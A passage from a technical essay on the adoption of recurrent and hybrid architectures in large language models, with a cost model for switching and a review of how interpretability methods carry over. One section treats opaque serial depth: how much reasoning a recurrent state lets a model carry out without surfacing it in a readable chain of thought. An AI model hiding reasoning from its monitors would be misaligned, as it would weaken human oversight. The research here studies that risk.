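|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a minority of attention layers | Alibaba (Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8), Moonshot (K3, K3.1 Pro), Z.ai (GLM-5.3-Flash), NVIDIA (Nemotron 3), IBM (Granite 4.0), Ant Group (Ring-linear) |
| Sliding windows, with full attention in the other layers | OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma 4), Meta (Muse Glimmer) |
| Sparse attention without recurrence | DeepSeek, MiniMax (M3) |
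| Not public | flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

Recurrence is now common among Chinese laboratories that publish their models and rare among the leading American ones, with NVIDIA and IBM as the main exceptions. hfviewer, a site that catalogues the structure of more than 2,400 published models, found linear-attention layers in 29% of the models it added in the quarter when K3 came out, up from almost none a year earlier. This shows that linear attention is spreading, but it is only a rough measure of how much, because the catalogue covers only models with public weights and probably counts many variants of the same few designs.

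### The silence of the closed laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their flagship models. The few disclosures are old or partial, and none describes the models these companies sell in late 2026. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI called the model "Transformer-style" and withheld further details, citing competition and safety. Google described the Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers in its 2025 report but gave no layer ratios. In interpretability papers from 2025, Anthropic's researchers held the attention patterns of Claude 3.5 Haiku fixed while they studied the rest of the network, so that model has attention layers, though it could also have recurrent ones.

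OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use windowed attention instead of recurrence, which weakly suggests that the companies' closed models do too. But a company might choose a simpler design for a model that other people will run on ordinary software, and a different one for the models it runs itself. Google's engineers have also adapted Kimi Delta Attention to TPUs, which shows that Google is interested in it but little else. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the models that outscore K3 are transformers with full attention, sparse transformers or hybrids, so K3's lower scores aren't evidence against recurrence.

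### Absorption, with a recurrent majority

The public record fits the view that transformers absorbed recurrent layers much better than the view that recurrent models displaced transformers. No large laboratory has made a pure recurrent model its flagship, and the most prominent recent hybrids still use attention in about a quarter of their token-mixing layers. They also keep the transformer's feed-forward parts, experts and most of its training method. In their comparisons, Moonshot and Ant Group put the recurrent layer into a model that was otherwise nearly the same as the full-attention one.

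Absorption implied that the share of attention layers would fall without reaching zero, which was only partly right. The share did fall, to between 10 and 16% in most hybrids up to early 2025, but Alibaba and Moonshot then chose about 25%. Alibaba kept that share when it scaled up from 80 billion to 397 billion parameters, and Moonshot kept it from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion. The share therefore looks more like a minimum set by the need for exact recall than a step toward pure recurrence.

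Full attention, as defined since 2017, has been displaced in at least one model, K3.1 Pro. Of its 93 token-mixing layers, 69 are recurrent, and the other 24 don't let each token read the whole text through the softmax. The model still looks up selected earlier tokens directly, and Qiao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a hybrid relies on this lookup for nearly everything it retrieves from far back.

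## How close a rival must come before it is adopted

Alibaba and Moonshot put recurrent layers into their largest models. MiniMax had done so earlier but then removed them, although they saved a great deal of arithmetic on long texts. A simple inequality helps explain why both choices can be sensible. It is only an illustration, and no laboratory has said that it decides this way.

### An adoption condition

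Let $B$ be what a laboratory would spend on compute to train and serve a model with its current architecture, the incumbent. A rival costs $c$ times as much per token. It also needs $g$ times as much compute to reach the same quality, because the laboratory must train it for longer or make it larger. With the rival, the laboratory would spend $Bcg$ and save $B(1-cg)$.

Against this saving stand a fixed switching cost $F$, for new kernels, retuning and serving software, and the risk of a hidden deficit, a weakness that the laboratory's tests miss and that appears only after it has committed itself. If the chance of such a deficit is $p$ and it would cost $L$ in failed runs, delay and lost customers, the expected loss is $pL$. Switching pays when

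$$B(1-cg)>F+pL$$

Suppose, in millions of dollars, that $B=1{,}000$, $F=50$ and $L=600$. The rival is 30% cheaper per token ($c=0.7$) but needs 5% more compute for equal quality ($g=1.05$). Its bill is 735, a saving of 265.

| Case | Saving | $F+pL$ | Does switching pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.3$ | 265 | 230 | yes |
| $p=0.5$ | 265 | 350 | no |
| equal cost and quality ($c=g=1$), $p=0.3$ | 0 | 230 | no |
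| incumbent becomes 5% cheaper, $p=0.3$ | 215 | 230 | no |

In the third case, the rival matches the incumbent on everything but still loses, because switching takes work and brings no benefit. The last case is roughly what happened to recurrent layers while engineers were making attention more efficient.

For the question of how close the rival must come, the condition can be solved for $g$:

$$g<\frac{1}{c}\left(1-\frac{F+pL}{B}\right)$$

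With $p=0.3$ the limit on $g$ is 1.10, so the rival may need at most 10% more compute than the incumbent. On MiniMax's fitted curve for full attention, 10% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.8%, so a rival that is 30% cheaper per token must come within about 0.8% of the incumbent's loss. If $p$ were 0.1, the limit would rise to 1.27, and the rival's loss could be up to 1.9% higher than the incumbent's. Greater confidence that the rival has no hidden problems therefore helps its case more than a small improvement to the layer.

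A rival that is better for the same compute has $g$ below 1. In Moonshot's experiment with small models, full attention needed roughly 16% more compute than the best hybrid, which gives $g\approx0.86$. At equal cost per token, the hybrid would save 138. That would cover the switching cost, but it would cover the risk as well only if $p$ were below about 0.15.

The value of $c$ depends on how long the texts are. MiniMax's formulas for training arithmetic give 0.84 at 8,192 tokens and 0.26 at 196,608. With $p=0.3$ and the other numbers unchanged, the hybrid becomes worthwhile at about 16,000 tokens. The true threshold is probably higher, because recurrent kernels leave more of the chip idle than attention does. Still, the effect of length shows why a laboratory that sells coding agents, which work with long texts, might switch when one that mostly answers short questions should not.

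A laboratory can also pay to test whether the deficit exists before spending $F$. At $p=0.5$, switching without a test loses 85 on average. With a perfect test, the laboratory would switch only in the half of cases where the rival has no deficit, and would gain $0.5\times(265-50)=107.5$ on average. It should be willing to spend up to that amount on testing. Real tests are imperfect, and a laboratory needs some of the new software before it can test anything.

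Still, this may best explain why Alibaba and Moonshot released hybrids with 80 and 48 billion parameters, respectively, before building ones with hundreds of billions or trillions. MiniMax, however, went directly from test models with 28 billion parameters to a product with 456 billion.

### The condition against the record

Nobody outside the companies knows their values of $F$, $p$ and $L$. They have published mostly the quality gap they could see and the saving they expected.

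| Decision | Quality gap known at the time | Saving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratories, pure recurrent models, 2023–24 | level on perplexity, poor at exact recall | decoding memory stops growing | no flagship model |
| MiniMax-Text-01, January 2025 | none on the usual tests | 74% of training arithmetic at 196,608 tokens | adopted |
| NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron-H, April 2025 | research hybrid ahead on 12 of 12 standard tests | up to six-sevenths of the KV cache | adopted |
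| Kimi K2 with 64 attention heads instead of 128, 2025 | loss about 0.5 to 1.2% higher | about 45% of inference arithmetic at 128,000 tokens | adopted |
| Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | hybrid ahead | up to 75% of the cache | adopted, then scaled up |
| MiniMax-M2, October 2025 | hybrid worse at multi-hop reasoning, size unpublished | large on long texts | recurrence dropped |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | smaller hybrid ahead by 1.6 points on average after pre-training | up to 75% of the cache | adopted |
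| MiniMax-M3 with sparse attention, 2026 | level on exam questions, 2.1 points behind on some retrieval tasks | attention arithmetic cut 28-fold at a million tokens | adopted |
| Sparse attention in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 2026 | loss within about 0.0001 | attention 7.6 times faster in prefill at a million tokens | adopted |

The size of the saving does not predict whether a rival is adopted. Pure recurrent models offered the largest memory saving but were not widely adopted. MiniMax's two decisions about recurrence are the most informative comparison. By the second, it had already incurred $F$ and could still have had the saving on long texts, but $p$ had risen.

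No company in the table adopted a recurrent design that it knew to be worse at recall. Two companies accepted small known losses in return for more efficient attention, a change whose drawbacks they had good reason to think they understood.

The condition also helps with the argument about lock-in. The weak point in Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is uncertainty about whether a rival is as good, which the condition represents as $p$. A laboratory that trains a large hybrid and publishes the result lowers $p$ for all its competitors but bears the risk of $L$ alone, so each laboratory has some reason to wait. Publishing kernels lowers $F$ for others in the same way.

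The Russian company Yandex seems to have benefited from both. Its 2025 model continued training one of Alibaba's Qwen transformers, so its architecture was more or less fixed. Yandex trained its next model from random parameters and adopted Kimi Delta Attention and two other methods that Moonshot used, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. Rebuilding the data, testing architectures and tuning took about six months in total.

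### Qwen's three tests

Alibaba's Qwen Team has described how it estimates quantities much like these. It judged every proposed change to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by its loss and benchmark scores, the resources it used in training, prefill and decoding, and its effect on stability and on the best training settings. Loss and benchmark scores together give an idea of $g$, the resource measurements give $c$, and the stability tests bear on $F$ and $p$.

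The team reports both loss and benchmark scores because a change in one doesn't reliably predict a change in the other. When it widened the residual stream from one vector to four with fixed weights, the loss fell by 0.021 and the benchmark average rose by 1.58 points. Letting the weights depend on the text lowered the loss by only 0.002 more but raised the average by another 1.98 points. Enlarging the table of embeddings for short word sequences from 20 to 200 times the size of the vocabulary lowered the loss from 1.553 to 1.526, but the score on competition mathematics fell from 37.4 to 35.3. Yandex's engineers also found that loss on held-out text predicted benchmark rankings poorly.

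The four residual vectors need few extra calculations, but the chip has to move them through memory. The team therefore removed a step that mixed the vectors with each other, which had brought no significant improvement, and stored them in 8 bits, which halved the amount of data to move. It also tried letting each layer read only the two most heavily used vectors. Loss and benchmarks hardly changed in pre-training, but quality dropped clearly after fine-tuning, so the team abandoned the idea. This was a small example of a hidden deficit, and it did little harm because the team found it before the full-size run.

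The team required a new recipe to be at least as stable as the one it replaced. Large models are prone to loss spikes, sudden jumps that can force engineers to restart a run from an earlier copy. Small models rarely show them at normal settings, so the team provoked them by holding the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at two or four times its best value. At four times the best rate, the Qwen3.5 design with the AdamW optimiser had 183 spikes per 10,000 steps, while the new recipe, with a different optimiser and the gated four-vector residual stream, had none. This doesn't show whether recurrence is stable, since Qwen3.5 was already a hybrid.

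A new design may also need new training settings. A test model with 156 billion parameters averaged 56.4 on seven benchmarks with the learning rate and batch size that Alibaba had used for Qwen3.5, and 60.6 with newly fitted ones. That gap is as large as the recurrent hybrid's lead over full attention in Qwen's earlier comparison, though the models and benchmarks differ. A laboratory that tried a good new architecture with its old settings could easily conclude that the architecture was no improvement.

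All of this is expensive, and the team says evaluation is its biggest bottleneck, much as Sun had said at MiniMax. It wants a cheaper test, run on mid-sized models, that reliably predicts how designs will rank after fine-tuning.

### How few modifications carry over

Before any of the large hybrids, researchers already knew that most improvements to the transformer disappear when somebody else tries them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in one Google codebase and trained each with the same settings. They compared each with a plain transformer of 223 million parameters on general text tasks and English-to-German translation, and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance.

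Most of the modifications that did help were small, added parameters, slowed the model down, or came from the same codebase. The plain transformer reached a loss of 1.838. SwiGLU, a gated version of the feed-forward layer, reached 1.789, and a simpler way of normalising vectors reached 1.821. Two mixture-of-experts designs reached 1.785 and 1.758 with about 5% more arithmetic but three to five times as many parameters. Two kinds of convolution designed to replace attention did much worse, at 1.989 and 2.047.

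To see whether each modification needed its own tuning, Narang and colleagues tried 25 alternative settings on one of them, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two settings improved it. Its early loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the plain transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

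The experiment has aged well. SwiGLU and the simpler normalisation are now standard in open models, and mixture-of-experts is common in large ones.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained 19 modified transformers with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. They also trained the unmodified model with three different random seeds, and its average score had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Testing 19 modifications at the usual 5% significance threshold gives a 62% chance of at least one false success, so they used a stricter threshold, which only two modifications passed. One of these, which moves some of the normalisation steps, failed to train at three billion parameters with any of three seeds. The other, Softpick,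 is a variant of softmax that sets small weights to exactly zero. It scored 0.9 points higher than the unmodified model at 1.2 billion parameters.

At three billion parameters, all seven of the promising modifications that finished training still beat the baseline, but they ranked in a different order than in the smaller tests. Small tests were therefore useful for predicting whether a change would help, but not which change would help most.

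Zhao and colleagues did not test recurrent layers, but their noise measurement is useful for judging hybrids. If scores on Moonshot's tests vary as little between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid's 0.5-point lead over full attention after pre-training could then be due to chance, but Kimi Linear's 1.6-point lead very probably would not be. However, Moonshot's tests include longer written answers, whose scores probably vary more.

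Narang's and Zhao's teams deliberately kept the training settings fixed, while Alibaba's engineers chose to retune theirs. Fixed settings show whether a change helps without extra work. A laboratory about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars wants to know how well the design performs after tuning, and will count the tuning as part of $F$. Tuning matters for recurrent layers because their results can depend heavily on how fast each head's memory decays. A comparison that uses settings chosen for a transformer will tend to favour the transformer.

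### Changes that spread with less resistance

Laboratories adopt some architectural changes quickly. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, over 60% of frontier models released in 2025 use mixture-of-experts. This design saves a lot of computation because the model uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token, less than 4% in K3. Mixture-of-experts also leaves attention, the KV cache and prefix caching unchanged, so a laboratory can expect the model to find information in long texts as well as before.

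When Yandex trained a mixture-of-experts model at the learning rate its scaling experiments recommended, the values inside the experts kept growing, and it had to add a training penalty to restrain them. Mixture-of-experts was also not adopted especially quickly, since Google researchers had put experts into transformers by 2020. By comparison, the adoption of hybrids has not been unusually slow.

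Muon, an optimiser from 2024, spread faster. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats the update to a whole matrix $M$ as one object. Any matrix can be written as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the update in each of several independent directions, and Muon replaces $M$ with approximately $UV^\top$. An update with strengths of 10 and 0.1 becomes one with strengths close to 1 and 1, so the weak direction is no longer drowned out. An exact calculation would be slow, so the software first scales the matrix down and then repeats a step such as

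$$X\leftarrow\tfrac12\,(3X-XX^\top X)$$

which moves a strength of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Qwen's engineers use eight steps of a refined version.

Muon took real work to adopt. Training software usually splits each matrix across processors, but Muon needs the whole matrix, so Alibaba wrote a new system to reassemble the pieces. Moonshot had to stabilise the method before using it for the trillion-parameter K2, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on that model's technical report. But Muon is an optimiser, so it doesn't change the architecture of the finished model. The serving software stays the same, and if Muon works poorly, the laboratory can go back to AdamW for the next run. This makes $L$ small. Alibaba, Moonshot and Yandex all use Muon.

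K3's attention residuals are the closest comparison with recurrence, because Moonshot presented the two together as the basis of the model. With attention residuals, each layer reads a softmax-weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs instead of a plain sum, so a late layer can draw mainly on one early layer. Raschka, citing the technical report, says this adds about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of inference. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* records Moonshot's claim of about 25% higher training efficiency at under 2% extra cost. With the 4% figure, $cg=1.04/1.25=0.83$, which would save about 17% of a training bill.

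Moonshot's claim has some independent support. Attention residuals lowered the training loss of a 28-layer model from 1.789 to 1.762 when Qwen Team tried them. On MiniMax's curve, that equals the gain from about 21% more compute, close to the 25% Moonshot claimed. Qwen's own gated residual also reached 1.762, and Alibaba kept it, as one would expect when the rival is only as good. Yandex, which had no such design, adopted attention residuals.

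Zhao and colleagues found the reverse. Attention residuals lowered the score of their 1.2-billion-parameter model by 6.1 points and that of their three-billion-parameter model by 6.7, and raised the smaller model's loss by 13%. Hyper-connections, a different way of widening the residual stream, lowered the score by 2.0 points and failed to train at the larger size, although a version of them raised Qwen's benchmark average. Zhao's team wrote its own implementations, and its version of hyper-connections lacked part of the original design. The large laboratories also mostly test mixture-of-experts models. So either these methods need scale and careful implementation, or the small study contains faults that nobody has found. Either way, a laboratory that relied on outside tests would have rejected something that Moonshot and Alibaba found valuable.

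These changes differ from recurrence mostly on the right-hand side of the condition. The estimated quality gain is larger for attention residuals than for recurrent layers (25% against about 16%), but not by enough to explain the difference in reception. Attention residuals do not change how the model remembers earlier tokens, whereas the weaknesses of recurrent layers appear in long conversations and agent work, where testing is most expensive.

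### Published thresholds and a selected sample

No laboratory appears to have published how much worse a design that needs less compute can perform and still be adopted. The closest evidence is Moonshot's decision not to give K2 128 attention heads, the number DeepSeek-V3 has. According to *Read on Kimi-K2*, 128 heads would have lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2%. They would also have raised the arithmetic needed for inference at 128,000 tokens by 83%. On MiniMax's curve, the same reduction in loss would otherwise take 6 to 16% more training compute. Moonshot judged the reduction too small to justify the extra inference compute in a model meant for long agent tasks.

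That means tolerating a loss up to about 1.2% higher in return for a 45% saving. Both designs were ordinary attention, so $F$ and $p$ were close to zero. A recurrent rival offering the same saving would have had to come closer in loss. Alibaba looks stricter. It accepted sparse attention when the loss was almost identical and long-text scores were about as good overall, and it rejected the lower-compute way of reading the residual stream as soon as quality fell after fine-tuning. Two companies are too few to say what the usual tolerance is.

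The wider record is also thin. Four companies account for eight of the nine rows in the table above, and their decisions are not independent, since each could read what the others had published. The record also favours designs that succeeded and companies that publish. The date of the sample matters too. Shortly after MiniMax released M2, Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* could still describe the largest and most capable open models as transformers built on versions of the original attention, but less than a year later the largest open model was a hybrid.

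Some rivals also never get as far as being considered for adoption. Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer and is now chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI, said at the TED AI conference in October 2025 that the technology is so powerful and flexible that it "stopped us from looking for better", VentureBeat reported. If he is right, the record overstates how good the transformer is relative to what people could have built, because the condition for adoption applies only to designs that somebody has developed far enough to test.

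Because $F$, $p$ and $L$ are unknown, one can always choose values that make a past decision look rational. The condition does make one testable prediction, however. Alibaba and Moonshot have published fast kernels and serving code, and K3 makes a severe hidden deficit in its design less likely, so both $F$ and $p$ have fallen for other laboratories. More laboratories that serve long texts should therefore adopt recurrent hybrids in 2027, even if the layers don't improve, except those for which sparse attention has already removed most of the saving. If laboratories with long-text products and no such alternative keep full attention, then habit or hardware matters more than the condition allows.

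## Whether interpretability tools carry over to recurrent and hybrid models

The laboratories that adopted recurrent layers cited less computation, lower memory use and better scores. None of them claimed that the layers were easier to understand than attention, and in one respect they are harder. Attention stores each token's key and value separately, so its weights record how much every earlier token contributed to an output. A recurrent layer merges the contributions into a single state. If plain linear attention stores the values 1 and 3 under the same key, the state holds 4, the same as if it had stored 2 twice, so nobody can tell from the state alone which tokens produced it.

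Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal computation. They developed most of their methods on transformers, and some of these depend on attention more than others.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows which earlier tokens each token drew on. Anyone who has the text as well as the state can recover something similar for a recurrent layer by writing out the recurrence. Ali and colleagues did this for Mamba in 2024 and found that it implicitly attends to earlier tokens, according to *Towards Universality* (2024). For Gated DeltaNet (GDN), the weight of token $j$ at position $i$ is

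$$w_{ij}=\beta_j\,q_i^\top\Big[\prod_{s=j+1}^{i}\alpha_s\,(I-\beta_sk_sk_s^\top)\Big]k_j$$

with the latest factor on the left. In the earlier example of the delta rule, the layer stored 1 under $k_1$ and then 3 under $k_2$, with $k_1\cdot k_2=0.5$, and a query equal to $k_1$ returned 2.25. The formula gives the two tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and $0.75\times1+0.5\times3=2.25$.

These weights add up to 1.25. In other cases they can be negative, because a later write can subtract part of what an earlier token stored. A map of these weights therefore can't be read as shares of attention, as a softmax map can. Computing the map for every pair of tokens also brings back the quadratic computation that the layer was designed to avoid. Attention maps carry over, but researchers have to rebuild them for each kind of recurrent layer and interpret them differently.

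### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Other tools work on the residual stream. Recurrent models have one too, so these tools transfer with little change. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced three transformer findings in Mamba and RWKV:

- Steering vectors can change a model's behaviour. A steering vector is the average difference between the model's internal vectors on positive and negative examples of a behaviour, such as factual and invented answers.
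- A "tuned lens", a small trained map from a middle layer's vector to a prediction of the next token, gives readable predictions that become more accurate in later layers.
- Probes, simple classifiers trained on internal vectors, can find the correct answer in a model that has been fine-tuned to give a wrong one.

The study also introduced state steering, which changes the compressed state instead of the residual stream.

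Sparse autoencoders rewrite each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, where each entry ideally stands for one recognisable concept. *Towards Universality* applied them to a Mamba model and a Pythia transformer of similar size, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The two models' layers still do not correspond one to one, because a Mamba block combines the roles of a transformer's attention and feed-forward parts, and the Mamba model has twice as many layers.

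An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't suit the recurrent state, which is a matrix rather than a vector. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses a dictionary whose entries are outer products, like the model's own writes to the state. For a 128 × 128 state, each entry needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Young replaced single writes in an 800-million-parameter Qwen3.5 model with the matching dictionary entry and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the replacement changed these probabilities less than deleting the write did. In a small Mamba-2 model the figure was 88.1%.

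But deletion is an easy baseline to beat. The median damage with the dictionary entry was 37% of the damage from deletion in layer 9, but 73% in layer 1 and 71% in layer 17. The same method did no better than chance on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and fewer than 1% of the entries reappeared when Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start. Researchers can therefore read the contents of recurrent state in very small models, but this is unproven in larger ones.

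Young could also steer the small Qwen model by editing its state. Young wrote a chosen direction into three consecutive positions at three times the normal strength. Words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third of them. The same edits failed on Mamba-2.

### Circuits that cross both kinds of layer

A head-level circuit is an account of which attention heads carry out a task. Researchers often look for one by activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of a model into another and seeing how the answer changes. Sharma and colleagues (2024) used this method to locate facts in Mamba. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) applied it to 12 transformers and hybrids with two-step questions, such as where a ball is, given only that it belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office. They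 copied the vector of the prompt's last token into the model's run on a story that puts Alice in the garden. The model should then output "office" if the vector carries the finished answer, or "garden" if it carries only the intermediate result, "Alice".

In every model, an attention layer looked up the place associated with "Alice". Only four of the 28 token-mixing layers in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H are attention layers, but they did 95% of this lookup. Eight heads in one layer reproduced almost the whole effect in Nemotron-H and 69 to 75% of it in IBM's Granite-H. So head-level circuits still explain most of the lookup, and a hybrid has fewer attention layers to search.

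A circuit made only of attention heads can be incomplete. Kale and colleagues swapped two people's locations in the memory of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the newly stored location by 1.3 to 2.7, so those layers were looking up the fact themselves. The shift was usually too small to change the answer, because attention had already made the original location much more likely. One of the four was a nine-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had made by shrinking a larger one, and the larger model showed no such lookup. An analyst therefore can't predict from the architecture whether a hybrid does this and has to test each model.

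The same experiments show that a probe can detect information without establishing that the model will use it. This weakness applies to transformers as well. After the main conversion, a probe could still find "Alice" in all 12 models, but in three hybrids with no further attention layer, moving the vector at that point no longer made the model look up Alice's location.

Recurrent layers can also control behaviour that attention maps don't explain. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, by having them read a passage and then keeping only the KV cache or only the recurrent state. With the cache alone, the models retained 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up stored items, and with the state alone they scored zero. When the models were instructed to answer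 in a particular language, the state alone preserved 70 to 80% of their compliance, while the cache alone preserved about 1%. With only the cache, a model told to answer in French could name French as the requested language but still replied in English.

Resetting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurs in training, which might explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the cache from one passage with the state from another, so that both halves were intact. In at least 99% of cases, the models took the looked-up value from the first passage and the language from the second. Tracing only attention in such a model would show how it finds the instruction but miss the mechanism that makes it comply. The experiments covered only language and persona, so it is unclear whether other standing instructions, such as safety rules, work the same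 way.

The finding that the state can't retrieve anything seems to conflict with Kale and colleagues' result, but the two groups mostly tested different recurrent layers, and a shift in the odds is a more sensitive measure than whether the answer is correct. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) also found that in Qwen3.5, attention matters more for answering questions by retrieval, while recurrent layers matter more for predicting ordinary text.

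### Massive activations

Massive activations are a few entries in a token's vector that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In transformers they stay fairly stable through most of the middle layers, and they usually belong to attention sinks, the tokens that absorb spare attention. Researchers find them by ranking tokens by their largest entry. In hybrids the top-ranked token changes from layer to layer, so this method can track different tokens at different layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* solved this by finding the token that receives the most attention, then following it through every layer.

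With this method, the study found that the large values spike just before each attention layer. In models with five kinds of recurrent layer and one attention layer in twelve, the peak came immediately before the attention layer in 99.4 to 100% of cases. In one example, a recurrent layer wrote the large value, and the next layer, an attention layer, used the token as a sink and then cancelled the value with an opposite update. When one layer in three was an attention layer, the values stayed high between attention layers, more as they do in a transformer. The same pattern appeared in 12 public hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters.

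The models depend heavily on these few numbers. In six GDN hybrids of up to 1.3 billion parameters, setting four entries of the first token's vector to zero before each attention layer cut average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6% to 29.4%. Zeroing four random entries instead made little difference. The relative loss in accuracy was 66% on extracting facts from filings to the US Food and Drug Administration, but 5% on everyday reasoning. Tools that carry over in principle may need recalibrating for each layer of a hybrid, since a vector just before an attention layer can look very different from one a few layers earlier.

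### Sequential reasoning in hidden state

Researchers also study a model by reading its chain of thought, which is useful partly because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. To continue from the result of its last layer, it must put that result into words. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in a model that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Each operation may combine only two numbers, but pairs can be added in parallel, so adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps.

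For a model with $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these rates of growth:

$$\text{transformer: } L(\log T+\log D),\qquad \text{recurrent network: } (L+T)\log D$$

For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the depth is about 1,700 for a transformer and about 1.6 million for a recurrent network, ignoring constants. On this estimate, a recurrent model could do a lot of reasoning that nobody can read, because its state passes from token to token without being put into words.

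The second formula describes a general recurrent network, whose steps must run one after another. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mamba and GDN are special cases. Depth is the length of the shortest computation that gives the same result, and the updates within one of these layers can be merged in pairs, as in the parallel scan used to train Mamba. Merging a million updates takes about 20 rounds. In GDN, each merge multiplies two matrices, which takes about 8 steps if they are 128 × 128, so a million tokens take roughly 160 steps rather than a million. Merging updates in pairs lets chips train these layers in parallel, but it also limits how much sequential reasoning the layers can hide.

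Sheffield and colleagues conclude that Mamba raises serial depth moderately and GDN somewhat more. They find Moonshot's Kimi K3 noticeably deeper per layer than ordinary transformers and call this "somewhat concerning", though probably less so than if Moonshot had reached the same depth by adding layers. Other designs could raise serial depth much further. A model that fed its internal vectors back into its first layer for 1,000 steps, instead of writing words, would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that Google's DiffusionGemma, which refines a block of text over several rounds, is 28.6 times as deep as the comparable Gemma 4 model if nobody can interpret what it passes between rounds, and 1.1 times as deep if people can.

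These numbers are upper bounds, and they depend on the counting rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put Gemma 3 1B at 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more to happen in one operation, get 1,954. Only ratios within one method mean much. The measure describes what an architecture permits, so K3's depth is not evidence that the model reasons in secret. Sheffield and colleagues still want developers to report the measure, because they do not think methods for reading internal states are mature enough to replace reading the chain of thought.

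### Tools built for the incumbent

The transformer therefore has an incumbent's advantage in the methods for studying it, as well as in kernels, training recipes and serving software. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) shows the problem on a small scale. It used a ready-made sparse autoencoder with 32,768 dictionary entries for a 70-million-parameter Pythia transformer. It found no robust public one for the middle layers of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, so it trained a new one with 12,288 entries. The difference in dictionary size made the comparison between the two models harder to interpret.

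Researchers' skills are probably specialized to transformers too. Someone who has spent years tracing attention heads has to learn new mathematics to trace how a recurrent state decays and is overwritten. Nobody seems to have measured how much this slows interpretability research.

There is little sign, however, that this investment protected the transformer. Alibaba and Moonshot adopted recurrence without waiting for interpretability tools. Several groups began studying the internals of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 hybrids after their release, and four of the 2026 studies described here used them. Interpretability research has so far followed adoption. The lack of tools would favour the transformer only if laboratories or their regulators ruled out deploying models that nobody could inspect.

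## What the record implies for an interpretable challenger

A laboratory could also build a model whose computation people can follow from the start, instead of training an ordinary one and studying it afterwards. Researchers call such models interpretable by design. Like recurrent models, they have to compete with the transformer, but most need more compute than it does, not less.

### Where interpretable designs stand

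Neural networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This is called superposition, and it means that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, from 2022, tried to discourage it with a new activation function (the non-linear step inside a feed-forward layer):

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

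Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit) activation function turns activations of 4, 1 and 1 into about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, so one strong neuron keeps most of its value. A signal spread evenly as 2, 2 and 2 shrinks to 0.67 in each neuron. In blinded tests, many more neurons matched a recognisable concept. SoLU alone hurt performance, but adding a normalisation step left little or no loss. Anthropic also found signs that the design made some concepts easier to read by hiding others.

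Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word 16 fixed "sense vectors" and built each output from a weighted sum of them:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is a sense vector of word $x_j$, and an ordinary transformer computes the weights $\alpha$. The sense vectors are the same in every context, so an edit to one has a similar effect everywhere. After Hewitt and colleagues edited the sense vectors of "MacBook" to replace Apple with HP, the model wrote about HP's computers. Their largest Backpack, with 170 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 20.1, compared with 20.2 for a transformer with 124 million parameters on the same text. The Backpack did better on LAMBADA (37.5% against 34.9%) but worse on BLiMP, a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%). They call the 37% increase in parameters a "tax"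 for the interface.

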